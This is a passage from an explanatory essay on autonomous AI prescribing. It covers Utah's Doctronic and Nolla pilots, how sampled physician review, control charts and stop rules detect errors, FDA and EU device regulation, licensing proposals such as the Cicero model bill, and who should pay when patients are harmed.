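The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the department had adopted many of their suggestions. It also complained that the Board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. The Board has only an advisory role, but the department invited it to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

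The state was right that doctors had been involved, but reviewers it chooses itself are a poor substitute for a body that can object in public. The department also wrote that it could change or cancel the pilot if "safety benchmarks are not met". This is less reassuring than it sounds because the agreement contains no numerical benchmarks.

The protest seems to have had some effect. HealthDay reported that the state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list and that Nolla became the first company to meet the Board before approval. A physician chosen by the Board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

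### Whether the AI needs the patient's medical record

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not blood-test results, blood-pressure readings or hospital letters. In a memorandum of 6 May, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's health record. It compared three options:

- Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the record, or if the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment.
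- Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these steps, but patients could decline and give a reason.
- Option C would leave the rules unchanged.

The Office recommended Option B. Option A could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The Office also compared the AI with ordinary renewals, noting that a pharmacist in Utah may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. It conceded that the comparison was imperfect, because a pharmacist meets the patient and because Doctronic's renewals are for long-term illness, where records matter most.

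The argument is weakest where it claims that a record would add little because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes metformin and statins, and the Office itself cites kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins as useful information in a health record. It also proposes that patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel have current laboratory results on file before each release. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, it wants a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. In effect, the Office has adopted a stricter rule for some of the riskier drugs, which seems right.

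The memorandum proposes other useful limits. It would remove flecainide from the list and prohibit the AI from renewing short courses of steroids. Before each renewal of the three blood-clot drugs, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and refer the case to a physician if any answer was yes. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90.

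### Nolla's first prescriptions and later pilots

Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla's can start a treatment. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history. The AI grades the acne and chooses from approved treatments that use eight creams and gels. The pilot excludes severe acne, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews.

Acne is a sensible place to try unsupervised prescribing, even though no doctor has diagnosed these patients and the AI could mistake another skin condition for acne. The drugs are much safer than many on Doctronic's list, and the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Patients can usually see for themselves if their skin gets worse, and they have weekly check-ins, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Nolla must also report adverse events to the state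 within 24 hours.

Accounts of Nolla's review schedule differ. HealthDay reports weekly reviews for 400 patients after the first 100, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews for 500 patients, then weekly reviews of a sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027, and HealthDay reports that the state could renew it for two more years.

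Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, and that it tested more than 10,000 cases before launch. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he hopes to treat patients from age 13 and that the company is exploring birth control. Success with acne creams in adults would be very weak evidence for either use. Michelle Mello of Stanford calls this kind of expansion "scope creep", according to TechTarget. She warns that once an AI system has been accepted, its vendor may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it first received.

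Utah has also approved pilots by August AI, which would renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness, which would design pelvic floor therapy for women. Neither pilot had begun by early October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, which is a clearer safeguard than the patient counts in Doctronic's Schedule B. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the programme (Bruce 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

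### What agreement with company physicians can show

Doctronic's reviewers must hold a Utah licence, but the agreement calls them the company's "in-house licensed physicians". They may be honest, but they work for a company that would save money by needing fewer of them. They also judged the renewals using information the AI had gathered. A physician could therefore agree with a renewal she would have refused if she had spoken to the patient herself.

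The 91% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with one another. If two physicians working separately agreed on 92% of renewals, the AI would be doing about as well as a third physician, but if they agreed on 99%, its results would be poor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* rightly calls for companies to publish this comparison, along with the results that justified each change of phase.

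A better test would use physicians with no stake in the company. They could interview 200 of the patients without seeing the AI's questions or decision, and then decide whether to renew each prescription. This would also reveal facts the AI had failed to ask about.

### What a 10% sample detects

Suppose a service renews 2,000 prescriptions a month, four of them dangerous, and a physician reviews a random 10%. Each dangerous renewal has a 90% chance of not being reviewed, so the chance that all four go unreviewed is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Even a perfect reviewer would find a dangerous renewal in only about one month in three. After six months, the service would have issued 24 dangerous renewals, and the reviewer would have a 92% chance of having found at least one.

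The next table gives the average number of dangerous renewals the service would issue by the time a reviewer found the first.

| Share of renewals reviewed | Reviewer recognises every danger | Reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 5% | 20 | 40 |

A 10% sample can therefore estimate how common ordinary mistakes are, but it is a slow way to find rare, serious ones. The service could find more of the serious ones without adding reviews. If 100 of the month's renewals were for blood thinners, the physician could check all 100 and a random 100 of the rest. If three of the four dangerous renewals involved blood thinners, a perfect reviewer would then find all three every month. The service would still need the random checks to find dangers nobody had predicted.

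### Harms that appear months later

Some harms occur only after a physician has reviewed the decision. Long-term prednisone can gradually weaken bones. A patient whose blood-pressure tablets have stopped working may feel well for years and then have a stroke. The Medical Licensing Board warned of a related risk, that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

Doctronic's phases depend on the number of patients, not on elapsed time. If 100 new patients joined each day, the first 1,250 would pass through in less than two weeks, and sampled review could begin before anyone had finished a 30-day supply. The pilot has moved much more slowly, but the agreement does not guarantee that slower pace. Each phase should also have a minimum follow-up period, long enough for patients to finish a 90-day supply and have any blood tests they need.

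Someone must also actively look for harm to patients. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes of which it "becomes aware", but a patient hospitalised with a bleed may not think to tell the company that renewed her prescription. A service could contact patients after 30 and 90 days and, with their consent, check hospital and laboratory records. It should track bleeds, emergency visits, abnormal blood tests, gaps in treatment and waiting times for escalated cases, separately for each high-risk drug and patient group. Comparing these results with those for similar patients at ordinary clinics would show whether the service was causing extra harm or preventing it.

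The delays between a mistake and its review add up. Suppose the service wrongly renews a drug on 1 March, the patient's kidneys are damaged by May, the hospital record arrives in June, and staff review it in early July. In those four months, a service that handles 2,000 renewals a month will have issued about 8,000 more.

### Control charts

Monitoring has to distinguish a real change from an ordinary bad month. A control chart does this by plotting a result over time and marking how far chance alone would normally move it.

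Suppose physicians review 200 renewals a month and usually find a mistake in 4%, or eight. The standard deviation, which measures the usual month-to-month variation, is

√(200 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 2.8

Control charts commonly set the alarm three standard deviations above the average. Here that is 8 + 3 × 2.8, or about 16.3, so 17 mistakes in one month would trigger an investigation. If the mistake rate stayed at 4%, this would happen by chance about once in several decades.

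If the rate doubled to 8%, the chart would have a 43% chance of raising the alarm each month and would take a little over two months on average to do so. If the rate rose to 6%, the average delay would be about ten months. A chart like this therefore detects sudden failures well but gradual decline poorly.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the excess from month to month. The service might count only mistakes above ten a month and raise the alarm when the running total reached ten. Months with 12, 13, 11 and 14 mistakes would add 2, 3, 1 and 4, and trigger the alarm in the fourth month, although none came close to 17. (If a month has fewer than ten mistakes, the total falls, but never below zero.)

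Neither chart suits very rare disasters. Nobody should wait for a trend in fatal overdoses, so the service should investigate each one immediately.

### Stop rules

Either Doctronic or the state can end their agreement at any time, for any reason. The state can also nullify it if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations and has no adequate plan to correct the failure. These are strong powers, but nobody knows in advance what would lead the state to use them. After a patient is harmed, the company can always argue that the case was unusual or that a fix is nearly ready.

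A stop rule settles the response beforehand. The imaginary service might use these:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The service renews a drug that is not on its list | Stop all automatic renewals immediately |
| An independent clinician finds that a renewal probably caused serious harm | Return that drug to full review the same day |
| A control chart raises an alarm | Review every decision until someone finds the cause |
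| More than 5% of escalated patients wait over 24 hours | Accept no new patients |

Each rule needs a named person with the authority to apply it, preferably someone outside the company, and should specify the evidence required to restart.

Rules for stopping the service can be too strict as well as too lax. Suppose 6,000 people are taking tablets from the service, and 10% of similar people are admitted to hospital each year for any reason. About 50 of its patients will then be admitted each month even if the service does no harm, so a rule that stopped it after any admission would close it almost at once. When the service stops, clinicians suddenly have to handle 2,000 requests a month. It needs a plan for that work before it launches, or patients will run out of tablets.

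### Retesting after an update

Doctronic intends to keep updating its AI. Major changes to the proposal need the state's written approval, but the agreement does not automatically return an updated AI to Phase One. A new model could therefore enter sampled review based on an older model's results.

Repeating every phase after each small change would be excessive and might discourage a company from fixing known faults. The amount of retesting should depend on what changed. Correcting a spelling mistake in a message needs little retesting, but a new language model, dose rule or escalation threshold needs much more, even if the company calls it a minor update.

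Suppose the renewal service wants to replace its language model. It could first run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 past requests, including every case that went wrong. If the two versions decide differently on 60 requests, independent clinicians can concentrate on those. They should look especially closely at any request that the old version escalated and the new one would renew, because the old version's safety record doesn't cover such renewals. The clinicians should also check a sample of the other 1,940, since both versions may make the same mistake.

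Old requests contain only patients' answers to the old version's questions, so the new version also needs live testing. It could begin with 5% of patients, with a clinician approving each decision and the old version ready to take over. If the update adds a drug or a new group of patients, that part of the service has no earlier record for comparison and should start again at full review.

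## Who authorises the system and who answers for harm

Retesting updates, following up patients and stopping a faulty service all cost money. Good evaluation results don't oblige anyone to do these things or make them unnecessary. Suppose an evaluation has shown that no more than 1 in 10,000 renewals from a prescription service causes serious harm. If the service issues 24,000 renewals a year, it may still seriously harm two or three patients annually. Those patients need someone to find out what went wrong, stop it from happening again and pay for their care.

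When a clinician checks each case, much of the duty to answer for harm falls on her. Once she no longer decides, a law or contract must assign that duty to someone else. The software can't hold it because it has no money and loses nothing when it is switched off. Regulators can make some duties a condition of using a system, and courts can order compensation after an injury.

### What the FDA treats as a device

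In the US, software needs the FDA's permission only if it counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excluded decision support software from that category if it meets four conditions. One condition, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must not analyse medical images or signals, so programs that read retinal photographs or X-rays remain devices.

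Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes two conditions that matter more here. The software must support or advise a health professional and let her review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. Unsupervised software can't meet these conditions because no professional reviews its decisions before they take effect.

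In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy for software that advises professionals. It now intends not to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter note that the FDA does not define this term. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) reports that the agency still oversees software that substitutes for clinical judgement or influences time-critical care. The change therefore helps companies that sell tools to doctors, but does not help those that want their software to work without a doctor.

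The exclusion also gives developers a reason to keep a doctor involved in name only. It depends on whether the software is intended to let her review its reasoning, not on whether she has time to. If she approves everything without reading it, patients get little more protection than from an unsupervised system, but the developer may still avoid FDA review.

### UpDoc's clearance

The insulin app UpDoc shows how narrow the FDA's permission has been so far. The FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025, but the company didn't announce this until the following June. The company calls it the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

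The FDA's decision summary mentions conversations by voice and text, but not a language model. This may explain why the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, which covers events up to at least March 2026, found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device. A hospital should be able to learn from the public record what kind of AI its patients will be talking to.

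If a patient reports a symptom that the physician's plan doesn't cover, the app abstains. It locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, so it doesn't have to judge whether the symptom matters. The conversation can still cause errors. If a patient says that her glucose is 118 and the app records 180, even a correct algorithm will calculate the dose from the wrong reading. The app limits how far each new dose can differ from the last, which should reduce the harm.

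UpDoc used the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older device was d-Nav, another insulin calculator. The FDA wrote "Not applicable" under "Clinical Studies". The evidence was mainly software documentation, a risk analysis, and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. This evidence is reasonable for a calculation that a physician has specified, but it doesn't show that patients have fewer dangerous episodes of low blood sugar than they would with ordinary care.

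The company says its platform can adjust medications, help with laboratory orders and coordinate with care teams, but the FDA's record of the clearance covers only insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes. A hospital that wants the platform to do more should ask what permission covers those other uses.

### Updates approved in advance

UpDoc's clearance included a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests they must pass. The company can release changes that are consistent with the plan without a new application, but federal law requires it to apply again before releasing a change that departs from the plan and could significantly affect safety.

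The plan covers six kinds of change. Some are minor, such as new colours for a glucose graph, but others could affect treatment, such as a higher maximum insulin dose, a new definition of low-blood-sugar symptoms, or adjustments for the carbohydrates in a meal. Each update must pass every automated test, and dosing must stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

UpDoc's plan is better than Doctronic's agreement with Utah, which requires approval of major changes but doesn't specify the tests for each kind of change. But the tests in UpDoc's plan cover the software and how people use it, not patients' health outcomes. For example, the company may add Spanish or Mandarin. If that includes spoken conversation, the app may mishear numbers more often in the new language, and checking the dosing calculation would not reveal the problem. A stricter plan would set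 a maximum error rate for spoken glucose readings in each language.

Such plans suit UpDoc because its dosing rules stay fixed. They would be much harder to write for a system in which a language model makes the clinical decisions, because a new model could change those decisions in ways that nobody had listed.

### What authorisation shows

*FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarises a study of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices. Only 34 (2.5%) were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three on patient-centred outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

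The other 1,354 aren't necessarily unsafe. Many AI devices assist a clinician with one small task, and it would take a very large trial to detect any effect on deaths. Some may also have been tested in trials that were never registered. But a hospital can't infer from authorisation alone that a device will improve its patients' health.

Reports of injuries after release are a poor substitute for trials. Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, cite an FDA estimate that people report only 0.5% of incidents involving medical devices. Morrell and colleagues add that the users of autonomous AI are patients, who can't judge its performance as well as a physician could. For example, a patient whose app renewed the wrong drug may think that her illness got worse.

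### Use before authorisation

The FDA is also trying the opposite order, in which patients use a device before the agency has authorised it. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO, a voluntary pilot for digital devices that treat long-term conditions, including heart disease, diabetes and mental illness. Akin's *FDA's TEMPO Pilot Seeks to Expand Access to Chronic Disease Technologies* explains that manufacturers may ask the FDA not to enforce the authorisation requirement while they collect and share data from real use. The FDA plans to select devices for use in ACCESS, a pilot run by the agency that administers Medicare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

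Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports that Cadence, Limbic, Dexcom and SonderMind are entering a pilot on these terms, and that critics say the companies largely define their own safety limits. Real use can provide evidence that laboratory tests can't, but if the critics are right, the pilot has a serious weakness, because a company that sets its own limits has a reason to make them loose enough that it won't have to stop.

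On 18 August 2026, the FDA separately asked for public comments on how it should regulate generative AI devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) gives the deadline as 19 October. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper proposes no policy change and does not address whether its ideas fit within the agency's existing powers. The discussion paper suggests rating software partly by how independently it acts, on a scale from giving information to fully autonomous action.

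The AMA wants the FDA's oversight of generative AI to depend on risk. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers also want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. Making developers responsible would also protect the groups' own members from blame, but their argument has merit because a clinic can't inspect a model's training or repair its code.

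### The European rules

European Union law divides responsibilities between developers and hospitals. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to evaluate a device clinically and keep monitoring it after release. They must report a death within 10 days and most other serious incidents within 15. They must also report a significant rise in minor incidents, which might reveal a fault before it causes a death.

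The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes any medical device that an outside body must assess. According to Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, hospitals must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and appoint overseers with the necessary competence and authority. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In a survey the paper cites, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready.

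Hospitals now have more time to prepare for the duties on high-risk AI. Dennstädt and colleagues expected these to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments have moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date probably applies to medical devices, which count as high-risk because other product-safety laws already cover them. Device law continues to apply in the meantime.

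In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical software as a device. NICE has limited its recommendation of DERM to three years, which gives DERM's maker a separate deadline for producing evidence, though only the NHS has to take account of that limit.

### Whether Article 14 allows a diagnosis that nobody checks

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it. This could be read as a ban on unsupervised use. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) considers the question for software that reads prostate MRI scans. If the software is highly confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. A radiologist reads all other scans. In earlier research that the paper cites, this kind of filtering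 cut radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

Shojaei and colleagues point out that "oversight" could mean checking each output or checking that the system works properly. They favour the second when safeguards are adequate and the software rules out cancer about as well as expert radiologists. Radiologists would then review a random sample of the cleared scans, scanner operators would flag poor images, and urologists and pathologists would report cancers the software missed. Staff could also override the software and send any scan to a radiologist.

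Their reading is plausible, because the Act requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's risk, autonomy and context. If every output needed a human check, there would be little autonomy to take into account. But a hospital that relied on this reading would be taking a legal risk, because it comes from an academic analysis of one imagined deployment rather than a court ruling, and Shojaei and colleagues want regulators to give clearer guidance.

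The right to override also does little for a patient whose scan nobody opens. If the software misses his cancer, the error may not be discovered until he develops symptoms years later. By then, the record of how the software reached its answer may be gone, because the Act only requires developers and hospitals to keep logs for six months. The manufacturer in this case must keep its technical documentation for ten years, but that requirement doesn't cover the logs. A hospital that lets software clear patients should keep the logs for at least as long as a missed disease could take to cause symptoms.

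### Approving a device or licensing a provider

Device regulators mostly judge a product before sale, but much of the risk depends on where and how a clinic uses it. Morrell and colleagues therefore suggest that the FDA also decide how much supervision each autonomous product needs, an approach borrowed from state rules for nurse practitioners. The lowest-risk products could work independently. Others would need a written protocol with a trained physician at the same practice, who could switch off individual functions. A regulator could revoke the protocol after complaints.

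The proposal supports its comparison of medical AI to nurse practitioners with a review that found letting nurse practitioners work independently improved access to care without reducing its quality. But nurse practitioners have years of clinical training, and their success isn't evidence that software would do as well. The proposed protocol is more useful, because it ties permission to a particular clinic and makes a particular doctor responsible for oversight there.

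Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel would go further and license AI much as states license doctors. (Emanuel also co-wrote the essay arguing that doctors may make good AI worse.) In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman describes how this would work in a rural clinic. The AI would first have to match the median human score on medical licensing exams. Clinicians would then supervise its work in the clinic and review its cases before it received a licence for limited tasks in that setting. The licence would last one or two years. Developers' fees would fund a new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, whose certification would bind the states.

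The exams would add little, since very high scores are now normal. The supervised period is much more valuable because it tests the AI on the clinic's own patients. Expiry would also require the developer to show that the system still works. However, the office would need an act of Congress, and testing every system in every clinic could be slow and expensive. Bergman wants hospitals to start now by testing products on their own patients and setting up ways to escalate cases and report harm.

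| Regime | Who gives permission | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device approval | FDA, or European assessment bodies | Defines the product and its intended use | Limited control over each clinic |
| Device approval with set levels of supervision | FDA | Names a doctor responsible for riskier products | Needs a physician at the practice |
| Federal licence | A new federal office | Tests the AI where it will work, and expires | Needs a new law and a lot of staff |
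| State sandbox | State agencies | Can start quickly and limit the number of patients | Standards differ between states |

State sandboxes such as Utah's are the quickest way to gather experience, but a company can choose the state with the easiest terms. Eric Bressman, who also favours licensing, told Penn LDI that states should agree on common standards rather than let developers set the terms.

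### The Cicero model bill

*The AI Medical Services Act*, a bill drafted by the US think tank Cicero Institute, would turn the sandbox into a permanent system of state licences. It would treat the company that runs the AI as a healthcare provider. A new state board would issue a provisional licence for up to two years, then a full one if the service met published benchmarks, which would require it to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human clinician.

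Some of the bill's safeguards are better than those in Doctronic's agreement. A company would have to keep a copy of every version of its AI for two years, so that investigators could rerun a past decision. It would need insurance, a bond, and a plan for transferring patients' data within 72 hours if it closed. The bill would also ban advertising during a consultation.

But the bill makes it much easier to permit AI than to restrict it. Only one of the board's 11 members would have to be a physician, and the governor could dismiss any member at will. A rule that materially restricted AI would need eight votes, while most other decisions would need only a majority of the members present. If the board took longer than 90 days to decide on a complete application (120 with an ethics review), the company would automatically get a provisional licence for up to 90 days if it swore that it met the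 minimum requirements. This rule has no exception for fully autonomous AI, so such a system could start treating patients because a staff shortage had delayed the board's decision.

The bill also weakens staged release. The board could limit a new service to certain areas or a maximum number of patients, but those limits would not apply to patients with several chronic conditions, or without timely access to a clinician, if a licensed physician referred them or confirmed that they qualified. Some of these patients have the most to gain, but they may also be the most likely to suffer a serious error. A service capped at 250 patients could therefore treat thousands, many of them seriously ill, before anyone knew how well it worked.

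The bill's relationship with federal law is also uncertain. It would license some services that have no FDA clearance, on the theory that they are professional care rather than devices for sale. But it states that it doesn't authorise anything federal law expressly prohibits, and a state can't decide for the FDA what counts as a device.

### Who pays when a patient is harmed

The prospect of paying compensation gives people a reason to prevent harm, so liability should fall on those who can do something about it.

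| Who pays | What they would have reason to do | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fix faults at every site, test updates and look for harm | May narrow the operating boundary so that more injuries count as misuse |
| Clinic or hospital | Test the system locally, staff the escalation path and switch the system off if necessary | Can't repair the software, and a small clinic may stop offering it |
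| Named prescriber | Check every case, or refuse to lend her name | Can't change the software either |
| Insurer | Charge more for risky systems, and insist on logs and audits | Has few past claims from which to estimate the risk |

The named prescriber is the worst person to hold liable for the system's errors, because she would sensibly insist on reviewing cases she would otherwise never see, and the system would no longer be unsupervised. Utah has suspended its conduct rules for clinicians in this position, and the Cicero bill would not make a company's medical director automatically liable for the AI's decisions. Both measures are reasonable if the company takes on the responsibility instead.

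The Cicero bill would give the company a duty of care to each patient, as a doctor has. An injured patient could then argue that a careful clinician would have acted differently, without having to find the fault in the code. But the bill would cap damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period if the company substantially complied with the law, except in cases of gross negligence.

Suppose a better laboratory connection costs a developer $300,000 a year and would prevent one serious injury a year. The injury costs the patient $400,000 in care and lost wages, and a court would award another $600,000 for pain and suffering. The bill lets each state set the cap, so the example assumes $250,000. The table shows what the developer would expect to pay each year without the better connection.

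| | Every injured patient claims | One in three claims |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $1,000,000 | $333,000 |
| Cap of $250,000 on pain and suffering | $650,000 | $217,000 |

If every injured patient claims, the developer saves money by preventing the injury, even with the cap. But if only one in three claims, the cap makes it cheaper to leave the fault in place. Many patients may never realise that an unsupervised decision harmed them, so a cap is hard to justify unless the developer must also look for injuries and tell patients about them.

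Insurance limits meant for one doctor may also be too low for software. The bill suggests cover of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, similar to a human specialist's, plus a bond of at least $50,000. An AI with a faulty dose rule could harm ten patients before anyone noticed, and if each lost $1 million, the policy would cover only three. Cover should increase with the number of patients and the time it takes to detect a fault.

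The fairest arrangement is probably to make the developer liable for errors the system makes inside its operating boundary, and the clinic liable if it used the system outside that boundary or ignored an escalated case. Patients can't be expected to know which happened, so the developer's insurer could pay them first and then recover the money from the clinic if the logs showed it was at fault.
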